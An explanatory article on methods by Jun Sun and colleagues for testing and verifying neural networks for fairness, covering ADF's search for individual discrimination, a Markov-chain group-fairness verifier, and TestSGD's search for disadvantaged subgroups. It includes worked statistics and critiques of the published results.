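# Verifying and testing neural networks for group fairness: the methods of Jun Sun and colleagues

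## What to check: discrimination against individuals and against groups

Automated decisions are group-fair when groups of people who differ in a feature such as gender, race or age receive a given prediction at nearly the same rate. Jun Sun, a professor of computer science at Singapore Management University, has worked with several teams of co-authors on ways to check neural networks for this property. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to example data, so nobody can tell whom it favours by reading its code.

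Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, give a method for deciding whether the gap between groups named by the user stays within a tolerance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *TestSGD*, search for disadvantaged groups that nobody has named. Some of these researchers share surnames. Bing Sun led the 2021 paper, Mengdi Zhang led TestSGD, and Peixin Zhang of Zhejiang University led the work on ADF, an older tool that tests for unfairness to individuals.

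Jun Sun's background is in formal methods, the branch of computer science that treats programs as mathematical objects and proves theorems about them. In his *Research Statement*, Sun (2023) gives discrimination by AI systems as an example of misplaced trust, and lists fairness, robustness and privacy as properties "which must be checked". He describes a formal guarantee as one that a program meets its requirements "all the time in all circumstances", but concedes that after decades of research such proofs are still mostly limited to small programs. The group fairness papers give weaker, statistical guarantees.

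The standard test case in these papers is Census Income, a public dataset from 1996 with 32,561 training records of 13 features each. It is used to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Another, German Credit, is used to predict whether a person is a good credit risk. Gender and age are protected features in both, meaning that they should not affect the outcome, and race is also protected in Census Income. If past decisions or pay favoured one group, a network can learn that preference from the records.

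### Individual discrimination and how ADF finds it

The most direct way to catch a network treating people differently is to change one person's gender on the form and see whether the answer changes. Formally, an input x is discriminatory for a network D if some other possible input x′ meets three conditions:

- x and x′ differ in at least one protected feature;
- x and x′ agree in every other feature;
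- D(x) ≠ D(x′), so the two inputs get different labels.

A single input is easy to check by trying the possible values of the protected features and seeing whether the label changes. The hard part is choosing which inputs to check. THEMIS, an early tool, picked them at random. AEQUITAS also started at random, then searched around each discriminatory input it found, using the same probability distribution over the features for every input to decide what to alter. Symbolic Generation (SG) fitted a small decision tree to the network's behaviour near an input and used a constraint solver to produce inputs that would take other branches of the tree, which is slow.

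ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) uses the gradient instead. The gradient measures how steeply the network's output rises or falls as each feature of an input increases. Any standard deep learning library can compute it quickly, but the tester needs access to the network's internals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) presented the tool in *White-box Fairness Testing through Adversarial Sampling*, which won a distinguished paper award at ICSE, a software engineering conference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) published a longer journal version, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*.

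The search has a global phase and a local one. In the global phase, ADF takes a record from the training data and checks whether it is discriminatory. If it is not, ADF looks at all its "twins", the copies that differ only in protected features, and picks the one whose output differs most from the original's. It then computes the gradient at both. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign for an unprotected feature, ADF moves that feature one step in the shared direction in both twins, so that they still differ only in protected features. It repeats this up to ten times to try to push only one of the twins across the network's decision boundary.

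The local phase starts from the discriminatory pairs that the global phase found and looks for more nearby. In this phase, unlike the global one, ADF prefers to alter features that barely affect the output, so that the two labels stay different.

An example from Census Income shows both phases. The starting record described a man working 40 hours a week, and changing only his sex did not change the network's label. In the first phase, ADF raised the hours to 41, shifted three other coded features by one step each and changed the country of birth. Changing the sex in this new record did change the label, so the two versions formed a discriminatory pair. The local phase then put the hours back to 40, and the labels for the man and the woman still differed, which made a second pair.

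In that example, the original record had the code for "missing" as its country of birth. ADF moved this code outside the permitted range, so a clipping step replaced it with the highest valid country code. Clipping keeps each value valid but doesn't ensure that the combination describes a person who is likely to exist, and a network's behaviour on improbable people is weak evidence about how it treats applicants. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) explicitly designed their generator to produce natural-looking discriminatory inputs.

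In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ADF found more discriminatory inputs than AEQUITAS and found them faster. Both tools generated 1,000 inputs in the global phase (600 for the small German Credit dataset) and up to 1,000 neighbours for each discriminatory input found. On the Census Income network, with age as the protected feature, ADF found 256,980 discriminatory inputs and AEQUITAS found 6,045. Across six combinations of dataset and feature, ADF found about 25 times as many on average, with ratios from 6 to 42. Of ADF's distinct inputs, 40.89% were discriminatory, compared with 18.22% for AEQUITAS. ADF took 59 to 107 seconds to collect 1,000 discriminatory inputs, on average about half as long as AEQUITAS and a seventh as long as SG. The journal version also covers text, where ADF replaces words with near-synonyms. ADF found 2.68 times as many discriminatory inputs this way as random replacement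 did.

The team collected so many discriminatory inputs in order to repair the network. They added a random 5% of these inputs to the training data, retrained the network, and then measured what share of randomly sampled inputs was still discriminatory. The share fell by 57.2% on average. For German Credit and age, it fell from 27.93% to 12.05%. This is a large improvement, but changing only the age still changes the credit rating for roughly one input in eight.

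### Group fairness, and how it comes apart from individual fairness

Group fairness compares rates. Write Y for the network's prediction, l for one particular prediction such as "approve", and F for a protected feature with values a and b, say male and female. Sun and colleagues count the network as fair if

$$|P(Y=l \mid F=a) - P(Y=l \mid F=b)| \le \xi$$

holds for every prediction l and every pair of values a and b. The left-hand side is the gap. On the right, ξ is the tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as fair. A strict version of the definition demands a gap of exactly zero, but hardly any real network would meet it. With ξ = 0.1, a network that approves 30% of men and 24% of women passes, since the gap is 6 percentage points. One that approves 30% and 18% fails.

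A network can satisfy group fairness even when every input is individually discriminatory, so group fairness is not just a looser version of individual fairness. Suppose a network approves men with even account numbers and women with odd ones, and half of each group has an even number. Changing the gender on any application flips the decision, so every input is discriminatory. Yet the network approves half the men and half the women, so the gap between their approval rates is zero and the network passes a group fairness check at any tolerance.

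A network can also discriminate against a group without discriminating against any individual. A network that does not use gender and approves everyone above a certain income cannot discriminate against an individual in the sense defined above. But if 60% of the men and 40% of the women in the population are above that income, the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, and the network fails the group test at a tolerance of 10. The test detects this gap only if income and gender are correlated in the test inputs, as they are in real data. A tester who cares about both kinds of discrimination therefore has to run both tests.

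### Why the authors moved to groups

Sun and colleagues grant that tools like ADF are impressive at producing instances of discrimination, but call them "incapable of verifying fairness". They are right. Finding a discriminatory pair proves that a network is unfair to someone, but even a long search that finds none doesn't prove the network is fair, because an untested input could still belong to such a pair.

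That limit applies to searching, but other methods try to prove individual fairness outright, which has been difficult. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes a study by Biswas and Rajan of 25 classifiers, in which the verifier found 19 unfair, could not decide on 6 and proved none fair. This is roughly what one would expect, since a single bad pair anywhere in the input space breaks the property. Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun instead build fairness in during training. They start with a network so simple that a verifier can prove it fair, then train it using only updates that provably keep it fair. For a network that already exists, a rate with a tolerance is a more forgiving standard, which a decent network has some chance of meeting.

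Zhang and colleagues give the other reason in the TestSGD paper, objecting that testing for individual discrimination "cannot provide a statistical measurement of fairness". Taken literally, this is too strong, because the retraining results above use such a measurement. The ADF paper, following AEQUITAS, reports the percentage of discriminatory inputs in a large random sample. For Census Income and age, this was 10.88% before retraining.

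The output of the search does not measure how unfair a network is. The figures 256,980 and 6,045 describe the same network and the same protected feature; they differ because the tools differ. About 52% of the distinct inputs that ADF generated in that experiment were discriminatory, nearly five times the share in the random sample, because ADF searches for discriminatory inputs. Measuring how unfair a network is, rather than checking whether it is ever unfair, requires sampling without steering towards such inputs.

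Even a sound percentage of discriminatory inputs doesn't show which group is worse off. It would be 100% in the account-number example, where neither men nor women are worse off as a group, and also 100% for a network that approves all men and no women. This seems the best argument for measuring groups directly, and it holds even if individual testing can produce a number. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025), which also studies individual discrimination, makes a related criticism. It argues that existing tools can generate hundreds of thousands of discriminatory instances, and that the structured patterns among them matter more than the isolated violations.

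### Estimating a rate, and what a PAC guarantee promises

Group fairness is defined in terms of the true rates over all possible inputs, which are too many to list. Thirteen features with ten values each would make ten trillion combinations. The practical approach is to estimate the rates by running randomly drawn inputs through the network and counting the results.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the arithmetic. They wanted to know how often their Census Income network predicts a high income for white men aged 40 to 59. They drew 1,000 inputs from that group, and the network predicted a high income for 283, so the estimated rate is 28.3%. The error margin at 95% confidence is

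$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.283 \times 0.717}{1000}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points, which puts the true rate between about 25.5% and 31.1%. (The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, so the 95% is itself an approximation, a good one at this sample size.)

A statement of this form is what computer scientists call a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to the error margin, usually written ε: the estimate may miss the true rate by up to ε. "Probably" refers to the failure probability: with some small chance, here 5%, the estimate misses by more than that. In symbols,

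$$P(|\text{estimate} - \text{true rate}| > \varepsilon) \le \text{failure probability}.$$

Sun and colleagues write δ for the failure probability, but TestSGD uses δ for the confidence level, which is one minus the failure probability.

The 5% is how often the procedure gives an estimate outside the margin. If a hundred testers each drew their own 1,000 inputs, about 95 of them would get an estimate within the margin. The other five or so would be further off and have no way of knowing it. Halving the margin takes four times as many draws. The formula does not depend on the size of the input space, so a thousand draws can give a useful estimate even for ten trillion combinations.

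A gap is the difference between two such rates. The two estimates can err in opposite directions, so the error margin for the gap has to allow for the sum of both errors. Unlike a search that finds nothing, a small estimated gap with a small margin is positive evidence of group fairness. But it is evidence only about rates, and the gap can easily be small even when the network treats a few individuals badly.

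### The order of work

In practice a check for group fairness runs as follows.

1. Choose the groups. The user either names them, for instance men and women, or lets TestSGD search through combinations of protected features.
2. Choose the tolerance. Sun and colleagues used 10 percentage points and describe this as a common threshold. No calculation supplies the right figure.
3. Choose the input distribution, that is, the probabilities with which to draw test inputs. This fixes the population to which the result applies.
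4. Draw inputs and run them through the network, until there are enough for the error margin and failure probability that the user wants. The 2021 method summarises these runs in a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next.
5. Estimate each group's rate and take the difference.
6. Compare the gap with the tolerance.
7. If the gap is too large, repair the network. Sun and colleagues adjust the weights of the neurons that contribute most to the gap, and TestSGD's authors retrain on extra examples from the affected group.

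A tester should choose the groups, the tolerance and the input distribution before sampling, because anyone who picks the tolerance after seeing the gap can make any network pass. The tester should also sample again after a network is repaired, because the old estimate applies only to the network before the repair.

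## Checking named groups with a learned Markov chain

When the user can name the groups, Sun and colleagues check how much the network's outcomes differ between them by using a Markov chain, a simplified model of the network learned from its behaviour on sampled inputs. For a pass or fail verdict, the chain does little more than count each group's outcomes, but a larger chain can also help locate the neurons responsible for a difference.

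### From sampled inputs to a verdict

The user first chooses the chain's states. A fairness check needs a start state, one state for each group and one for each possible prediction. For gender in the Census Income dataset, the five states are start, male, female, income above $50,000, and income of $50,000 or less.

The program then draws a random input, runs the network on it and records the trace, for instance start → male → above $50,000. It repeats this many times and counts the moves between states. If $n_p$ moves start at state p and $n_{pq}$ of them go to state q, the estimated probability of moving from p to q is $n_{pq}/n_p$.

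Sun and colleagues used 2,850 traces for the gender check. The probabilities they published fit 1,420 men, 1,249 of them with a high predicted income, and 1,430 women, 1,213 of them with a high predicted income. (These counts are a reconstruction; the paper gives only the probabilities.) The two rates are

$$\frac{1249}{1420} \approx 0.8796 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1213}{1430} \approx 0.8483,$$

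so the gap is 0.0313, or about 3 percentage points. The inputs were uniformly random combinations of feature values, so these are not rates for real applicants.

In a chain this small, each group's rate is the probability of a single move. If other states lie between the group and the prediction, there are several routes, and a program called a probabilistic model checker finds the total probability of reaching the prediction by solving a system of linear equations.

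The last step is to compare the estimated gap with the tolerance ξ. The network passes at ξ = 0.10 and would fail at ξ = 0.02. The comparison ignores the estimate's error margin, so at ξ = 0.10 an estimated gap of 0.099 passes and one of 0.101 fails, although the true gap could be on the other side of the tolerance in either case. The method has no "undecided" result, but a careful tester can add one by passing the network only if the estimate plus the margin is within the tolerance, failing it only if the estimate minus the margin is above the tolerance, and drawing more inputs otherwise.

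SOCRATES, an earlier open-source platform from the same group (Pham, Li and Sun, 2020), has a buffer of this kind. Sun and colleagues later built their fairness checker on this platform. One of its engines tests whether a property holds for at least a given share of inputs, such as 95%. The user has to set a zone around that figure, such as 94.5% to 95.5%, and the engine's stated error rates apply only if the true figure is outside the zone.

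### When to stop sampling

Sampling continues until every state p has enough visits. With error margin ε, failure probability δ and m states in the chain, enough means

$$n_p \ge \frac{2\ln(2m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\frac14-\left(d_p-\frac{2\varepsilon}{3}\right)^2\right].$$

$d_p$ is the largest distance between 1/2 and the estimated probability of any move out of p. The m inside the logarithm divides the permitted failure probability among the states. The term in square brackets is close to its maximum of 1/4 when the next move is close to an even choice between two states. It shrinks when one next state is nearly certain, because a rate near 0 or 1 varies less from sample to sample.

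Once every state has enough visits, each group's estimated rate should be within ε of the true rate, except with probability δ. If both groups' rates are within ε, the gap is within 2ε of its true value. The chance that both are within ε is at least (1 − δ)², since the men and the women are separate draws, so the chance of a larger miss is at most

$$1-(1-\delta)^2 = 2\delta-\delta^2.$$

Sun and colleagues wanted to estimate the gap to within 0.01 with a failure probability of 0.1. Working backwards, they needed to estimate each rate to within ε = 0.005 with a failure probability of δ = 1 − √0.9, or about 0.05.

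### Eight checks on four datasets

With these settings and a tolerance of 0.10, Sun and colleagues ran eight checks. Besides Census Income and German Credit, they used Bank Marketing and Jigsaw. Bank Marketing has 45,000 records and is used to predict whether a client will take out a term deposit. Jigsaw is a set of 313,000 online comments that a network labels toxic or non-toxic. The Jigsaw network is recurrent, so it reads a comment word by word and feeds its internal state back in at each step. The team took real comments and replaced words with synonyms, because random strings of words would not make sensible comments.

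| Dataset and feature | Groups | Traces | Largest gap | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, race | 5 | 12,500 | 0.0588 | pass | 4.13 s |
| Census Income, age | 9 | 23,500 | 0.0498 | pass | 6.31 s |
| Census Income, gender | 2 | 2,850 | 0.0313 | pass | 0.98 s |
| German Credit, age | 8 | 22,750 | 0.1683 | **fail** | 6.72 s |
| German Credit, gender | 2 | 2,850 | 0.0274 | pass | 1.01 s |
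| Bank Marketing, age | 9 | 27,200 | 0.0156 | pass | 6.33 s |
| Jigsaw, religion | 7 | 35,250 | 0.0756 | pass | 29.6 min |
| Jigsaw, race | 4 | 30,550 | 0.0007 | pass | 27.3 min |

(The number of groups is the number of states in the chain minus the start and the two predictions.)

Seven checks passed, and the check of German Credit by age failed. The Jigsaw checks took about half an hour because looking up synonyms and running a recurrent network are slow, and because most comments do not mention any of the groups.

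The one failure, on German Credit, depends on how finely the tester divides the ages. Sun and colleagues merged the ages into two groups to compare their method with FairSquare and VeriFair, two older tools that handle only two groups at a time, and German Credit then passed. A wide age band averages over the narrow ones inside it and can hide bad treatment of one of them, so a pass by age means little unless the tester also reports the bands.

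### Fewer traces than the rule requires

The trace counts in the table are too small for the stopping rule. The following is a calculation from the paper's own settings for Census Income and gender. With ε = 0.005, δ = 0.05 and five states, 2m/δ is 200. The start state leads to male and female about equally often, so the bracket is almost exactly 1/4, and the rule requires

$$\frac{2}{0.005^2}\times\ln(200)\times\frac14 \approx 106{,}000$$

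traces. The paper reports 2,850. The start state does not matter for the verdict, but leaving it out does not help: the rule still requires about 46,000 men and 55,500 women, and the sample had about 1,400 of each.

A likely explanation is that the program includes impossible moves when it computes $d_p$. The start state never leads straight to a prediction, so that move has an estimated probability of 0, as far from 1/2 as possible. Including such moves would make the bracket tiny for every state and lower the requirement to about 1,408 visits, just below the sample of 1,420 men and 1,430 women. But 1,408 visits are enough only for a rate very close to 0 or 1, and the rates here are around 0.85.

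This reading doesn't explain the trace count for Census Income and race. It would require about 1,530 visits per group, or roughly 7,700 traces if the draws were even, but the paper reports 12,500. The extended version of the paper and the published chapter give the same trace counts, without comment. Pham and colleagues released the SOCRATES source code on figshare, and the code of the fairness checker built on it would show how the program computes $d_p$.

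How much does the shortfall matter? With about 1,425 draws per gender, the ordinary 95% margin on the gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8796\times0.1204}{1420}+\frac{0.8483\times0.1517}{1430}}\approx 0.025.$$

The true gap is therefore probably between 0.6 and 5.6 percentage points. That is well below 10, so the pass still holds, but the estimate is less precise than claimed. The same arithmetic gives about a 44% chance that the estimate misses the true gap by more than one percentage point, compared with the paper's stated maximum of 10%.

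The German Credit failure is also too large to attribute to chance. The gap is 0.068 above the tolerance, while the margin of error for a pair of groups is at most about 0.026 if the draws were spread evenly, with about 2,800 per age group. Chance would not explain the excess even though this is the largest of 28 pairwise gaps. The pass for Jigsaw and religion is less certain. Its gap is only 0.024 below the tolerance, and the margin of error could be larger than that, since the paper does not give the number of comments per religion.

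The remedy takes little time for tabular data. The gender check handled about 2,900 traces a second, so 111,000 traces, enough to include the required number of women, would take well under a minute.

### What the chain adds to a plain count

A plain count of each group's predictions would be enough to reach these verdicts without a Markov chain. Sun and colleagues tried this, which they called statistical model checking, with the same number of samples and the ages and other features merged into two groups. All eight verdicts matched those from the Markov chains. Building the chains added about 2.4% to the running time, a figure that mostly reflects the slow Jigsaw checks. For the tabular networks, it added between 9% and 47%, but always less than a third of a second.

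They prefer a chain because a bare verdict "often provides no insight". If a network fails, its owner will want to know which features or neurons are responsible and what to change. They also say that a chain with loops can represent behaviour of unlimited length, as in a recurrent network, and that a chain can serve as a readable argument for why a network is fair. The last reason is weak for the chains behind the table, which show each group's rates but not how the network arrives at them.

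The argument for using a Markov chain therefore depends on the larger chains, which Sun and colleagues build only for diagnosis. These have extra states for other features and for hidden neurons, the units between the network's input and its output. A neuron's activation is a continuous number, so a clustering algorithm groups its values into a few ranges, and each range becomes a state.

### Finding and adjusting the responsible neurons

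To rank features and neurons, Sun and colleagues give each one a sensitivity score. Let I be a feature or neuron with states $I_1, I_2, \dots$, let $S_0$ be the start state and l the prediction of interest, and let reach(s, s′) be the probability of getting from s to s′. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}(I)=\sum_i \text{reach}(S_0,I_i)\cdot\text{reach}(I_i,l)\cdot\max_{f,g}\big(\text{reach}(f,I_i)-\text{reach}(g,I_i)\big),$$

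where f and g range over the protected groups. For each state, the score multiplies how common the state is, how often it leads to the prediction, and how much more often one group reaches it than another. For Census Income and gender, capital gain got the highest score.

Small numbers show how this works and where it goes wrong. Suppose that half the applicants are men, and that a neuron is "high" for 70% of men and 50% of women, so for 60% overall. The network approves 90% of applicants when the neuron is high and 20% when it is low. The score is

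$$0.6\times0.9\times0.2+0.4\times0.2\times0.2=0.124.$$

A second neuron in the same network could also be high for 70% of men and 50% of women but have no connection with the outcome. The network would then approve 62% of applicants, the same overall rate as before, whether the neuron is high or low. The neuron's score is 0.6 × 0.62 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.62 × 0.2, which is again 0.124. For any neuron with two states, in a chain without loops that runs from the group through the neuron to the prediction, the score equals the overall approval rate times the difference between the groups' activation rates. The ranking therefore depends only on how differently the groups activate a neuron, not on whether the neuron affects the decision.

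The repair step is less exposed to this problem than it might seem, because it measures the gap directly. It adjusts the weights of the top-ranked neurons, ten for the tabular networks and three for the Jigsaw one, by particle swarm optimization. Each "particle" is one candidate set of weights. At every step it moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best set it has found so far, and partly towards the best set that any particle has found. "Best" means the lowest value of

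$$\text{gap}+\alpha\,(1-\text{accuracy}),$$

with α = 0.1 in the experiments, so the search will give up almost ten percentage points of accuracy to close the gap by one. Each weight can end up anywhere between zero and twice its original value. The search stops after 100 rounds, or after ten rounds without improvement, or once the network passes.

In the published description, all particles start at the original weights with zero velocity. Under the update rule given there, they would never move, so the actual program must spread them out in some way the description omits.

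| Repair | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 0.1683 | 0.1125 | 1.0000 | 0.9450 |
| Census Income, race | 0.0588 | 0.0225 | 0.8818 | 0.8645 |
| Census Income, gender | 0.0313 | 0.0070 | 0.8818 | 0.8606 |
| Jigsaw, religion | 0.0756 | 0.0590 | 0.9166 | 0.9100 |

Repair shrank the gap every time, and accuracy usually fell by one or two points. But the only network that needed repair still fails, because its gap of 0.1125 is above the limit of 0.10. It also gets more than one in twenty cases wrong, while the original made no errors. The search measures accuracy on the training data, and a perfect score there suggests that the original network had memorised its records, so the change in accuracy for new applicants could be quite different.

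The search also keeps the weights with the smallest estimated gap. This favours estimates that are low by chance, which is another reason to sample again after a repair. Sun and colleagues did not try adjusting ten randomly chosen neurons, so their results don't show whether the sensitivity ranking helped.

### When the chain includes hidden neurons

A chain with hidden states can give the wrong gap between groups, however many traces it is learned from. The next move in a Markov chain depends only on the current state, so once a trace reaches a neuron's state, the chain has no record of whether the trace came from a man or a woman.

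Suppose that a network approves an applicant exactly when neuron B is active, and that B is active for 80% of men and 40% of women. The true gap is 40 percentage points. Now build a chain that goes from gender to the state of a different neuron, A, and from there to the decision. A is active for half the men and half the women, regardless of B. Half the applicants are men, so the network approves 60% of the applicants for whom A is active and 60% of the rest. The chain's approval rate for men is

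$$0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.6=0.6,$$

and the sum for women is the same. The chain gives a gap of zero, because the whole effect runs through B. More sampling would only confirm the 60%.

The PAC guarantee doesn't cover this error. It bounds the difference between the estimated and true transition probabilities, and in this example every estimate is exactly right. This error doesn't affect the verdicts in the table because their chains go straight from the group to the prediction.

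Loops can also make the result less accurate. If traces stay for long in states where the outcome is still open, small errors in the transition probabilities can grow into large errors in the result. Sun and colleagues adapted their guarantee from an earlier theorem, co-authored by Jun Sun, on learning Markov chains. That theorem requires (1.1 × B)² times as many visits as the stopping rule above, where B depends on the chain's "conditioning", which describes how quickly traces leave these open states.

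For example, consider a state from which a trace moves to "toxic" with probability 0.01, moves to "non-toxic" with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays for another step. The true chance of ending at "toxic" is 50%. If the estimates of the two probabilities are 0.0125 and 0.0075, their errors add up to 0.005, the margin used in the experiments. But the estimated chance of ending at "toxic" is then 0.0125/0.02, or 62.5%, an error 25 times as large as the margin. For this chain B is 50, so the earlier theorem would require about 3,000 times as many visits.

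In their appendix, Sun and colleagues set the whole factor to 1. They argue that they don't need it because it corrects for Laplace smoothing, which they don't use. Laplace smoothing adds a little to every count so that no possible move gets a probability of zero. Their argument justifies dropping the 1.1 but not B, because sampling errors grow in a loop with or without smoothing.

This does not affect the verdicts in the table. Each group's rate is the probability of a single move, directly from the group to a prediction, so no error can build up. B is 2 for the whole chain because a trace needs two moves to get from the start to a prediction, but the verdict does not depend on the first move. The published proof does not establish the guarantee for chains with loops.

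The paper's example of a looped chain comes from the Jigsaw network. The chain passes through two states of one cell of the recurrent network, and one of its moves has a probability of 0.0002, far below the error of 0.005 that the experiments allowed. According to the chain, the probability of a "toxic" label is 0.0263 for comments mentioning white people, 0.0362 for Black people and 0.0112 for others, a gap of 0.025. The direct check on race for the same dataset found a gap of 0.0007. Both gaps are far below the tolerance, and they are not strictly comparable because the chain used three racial groups and the direct check used four. But if the three groups came from merging the four, merging could only have narrowed the gap. The larger gap would then have to come from sampling error or from the looped chain itself, so the direct count is the safer figure to report.

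## Searching for groups that nobody named

A network can treat men and women alike, and Black and white people alike, and still disadvantage a combination of race and gender. Suppose that a bank has equal numbers of applicants in four groups and that its network approves them at these rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 30% |
| Black | 30% | 70% |

A model can approve 50% of men and 50% of women, and 50% of Black and 50% of white applicants, yet approve white women and Black men at a rate 40 percentage points below everyone else's. Separate checks on gender and race would find no gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and named it after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), it also happens in practice,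 as common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfy the test for each listed group while leaving substantial gaps for combinations of those groups.

The Markov chain method would detect the gap in this example if the user named the four combinations as groups. But the user has to know which combinations to name, and there can be thousands. TestSGD searches for these combinations automatically.

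### How TestSGD builds groups

TestSGD begins with simple conditions, called rules, on each protected feature. For a categorical feature, a rule selects at least one of its values but not all of them. Race has five values in Census Income, so it has 30 possible rules, such as "white" or "white or Asian". For a continuous feature such as age, TestSGD divides the range into ten equal intervals, and a rule is a run of neighbouring intervals, such as 40 to 59.

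A rule set combines rules on different features, for instance male, white and aged 40 to 59. Census Income allows about 5,000 rule sets. TestSGD keeps a rule set only if its support, the share of training records that satisfy every rule in the set, is at least 5%. This leaves 880 rule sets. Zhang and colleagues wanted to exclude groups such as men aged 100 or over, where a gap would probably reflect a shortage of data.

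For text, a rule requires the text to contain a particular identity term, such as "gay" or "buddhist". The team used 48 terms in four categories (gender, race, religion and age). The support threshold is much weaker than for other data, because texts count towards it if they contain any term from the same category. A rule set of "gay" and "taoist" can meet it even if no text in the data contains both words.

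### Estimating one gap

For each rule set, TestSGD generates equal numbers of samples inside and outside the group. For tabular data, it picks a training record from inside or outside the group, as needed, and changes one randomly chosen unprotected feature by 1 if it is a whole number or 0.01 if it is a decimal. For text, it finds a comment containing a term from the right category and replaces it with the group's term, so "I am a lesbian" becomes "I am a gay".

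The gap is the difference between the group's rate of a given prediction and the rate for everyone outside the group. In the bank example, white women have a rate of 30% and everyone else averages 56.7%, so TestSGD would report a gap of 26.7 points.

Write $\phi_r$ for the estimated rate inside the group, $\phi_{\neg r}$ for the rate outside, and n for the number of samples on each side. The error margin is the sum of the margins for the two rates:

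$$\varepsilon = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi_r(1-\phi_r)}{n}} + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi_{\neg r}(1-\phi_{\neg r})}{n}}.$$

In the Census Income example, the network predicted a high income for 283 of 1,000 white men aged 40 to 59 and for 91 of 1,000 other people. The gap is 28.3 − 9.1 = 19.2 percentage points, and the margin is 2.8 + 1.8 = 4.6 percentage points.

TestSGD draws at least 1,000 samples per side and continues until the margin is at most 5 points. The margin is widest when both rates are 50%. It then equals 1.96/√n, so the rule requires

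$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}537.$$

No group therefore needs more than about 1,540 samples per side, whatever the network or the number of features.

Zhang and colleagues give the result a confidence of 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, the chance that both rates are within their own margins. This is too modest for a single rule set. The estimated gap can be within 4.6 points of the truth even if one of the rates misses its margin, and the two errors often partly cancel. The standard error of the gap (the typical size of its sampling error) is

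$$\sqrt{\frac{0.283\times0.717}{1000}+\frac{0.091\times0.909}{1000}}\approx 0.017,$$

so an ordinary 95% margin would be 3.3 points. The wider margin of 4.6 points has a confidence of about 99.3%.

### Eight networks

Zhang and colleagues ran TestSGD on eight networks, six for tabular data and two for text. The table gives the largest gap for each.

| Dataset and prediction | Group | Rate inside | Rate outside | Gap (points) | Rule sets | Time |
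|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: high risk of reoffending | Hispanic or other-race men aged 40 or over | 20.7% | 83.1% | 62.4 | 1,590 | 15 min |
| Crime: high violent crime in a community | at least 40% of women divorced, at most 80% of residents white | 83.8% | 23.2% | 60.7 | 13,282 | 8.1 h |
| Bank Marketing: takes out a deposit | aged 10 to 89 | 3.3% | 41.5% | 38.2 | 34 | 2 min |
| German Credit: good credit risk | women aged 60 to 69 | 72.5% | 50.6% | 21.9 | 53 | 2 min |
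| Census Income: high income | white or Asian-Pacific men aged 40 to 79 | 29.9% | 9.7% | 20.2 | 880 | 14 min |
| Law School: passes the bar exam | Asian or Black men | 84.5% | 99.5% | 15.0 | 17 | 18 s |
| IMDB: positive film review | "european" and "young" | 56.0% | 49.4% | 6.6 | 876 | 19.2 h |
| Wikipedia comments: toxic | "gay" and "taoist" | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.5 | 732 | 9.7 h |

All six tabular networks have a gap above 10 points, the tolerance in the 2021 experiments. The text networks have much smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because a single word has little influence in a long text. The text networks are also slower to test, because generating texts takes longer than altering records.

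The search on Crime cannot have been exhaustive, because the dataset's ten continuous protected features allow more than 10<sup>17</sup> rule sets. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2024), who developed a similar later tool called *Fairpriori*, report that TestSGD lets the user limit the length of a rule set. The three worst groups in Crime all combine two features, so the search may have stopped at pairs. A search that stopped there could miss discrimination against groups defined by three features.

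The 2022 preprint also contains some slips. For Bank Marketing, it gives clients aged 10 to 69 a rate of 26.6% and older clients 3.8%. These figures must be the wrong way round, because the text describes the finding as discrimination against younger clients and the rate for ages 10 to 59 is only 4.7%. A German Credit entry lists a gap of 15.5 points between rates of 52.6% and 47.1%, which are 5.5 points apart. Readers who want to quote these entries can check them against the journal version, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2023.

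### Retraining on the worst group

To reduce a gap, Zhang and colleagues generate more samples from the affected group and keep those for which the network already predicts the outcome it gives that group less often. They add these to the training data and retrain the network, trying amounts from 50 samples up to 10% of the dataset. Unlike the weight repair in the 2021 method, this does not require access to individual neurons.

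The gap shrank for all eight networks, while accuracy fell by at most about three points. For Census Income, the gap halved from 20.2 to 10.1 points. It shrank the most for COMPAS, from 62.4 to 4.2. (The preprint's text gives the starting figure as 57.7, but its tables give 62.4.) For Crime, it fell only from 60.7 to 51.4, which the team attributes to the dataset having more than 100 features, many of them continuous.

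The COMPAS result looks less like a success when the rates are compared, because retraining closed the gap by treating the better-off group almost as harshly as the rest. The share of older Hispanic and other-race men rated high risk rose from 20.7% to 80.9%, while the share for everyone else hardly changed, from 83.1% to 85.1%. In German Credit the gap reversed, and the rate for women aged 60 to 69 went from well above everyone else's to 7.3 points below it.

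After retraining, Zhang and colleagues measured only the original rule set. A tester should repeat the whole search, because another group may now have the largest gap.

### What the support threshold does to the result

The choice of support threshold can decide whether a network passes. For Law School, the largest gap is 15.0 points at a threshold of 5% and 1.0 point at 10%. With a tolerance of 10 points, the same network fails at 5% and passes at 10%. At 1%, the worst-treated group is Black men, with a gap of 16.3 points. Zhang and colleagues say that choosing the right threshold is complicated and that lawmakers should probably decide it.

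For COMPAS, they report that no rule set reaches 20% support. This is hard to believe, since Zhou and colleagues found that men make up 81% of the COMPAS records and African-American men 43%. The 83.1% rate of high-risk predictions is also nearly twice the 44% that Zhou and colleagues got from their own COMPAS network. Someone should rerun the COMPAS experiment and check the labels before relying on the largest gap in the table.

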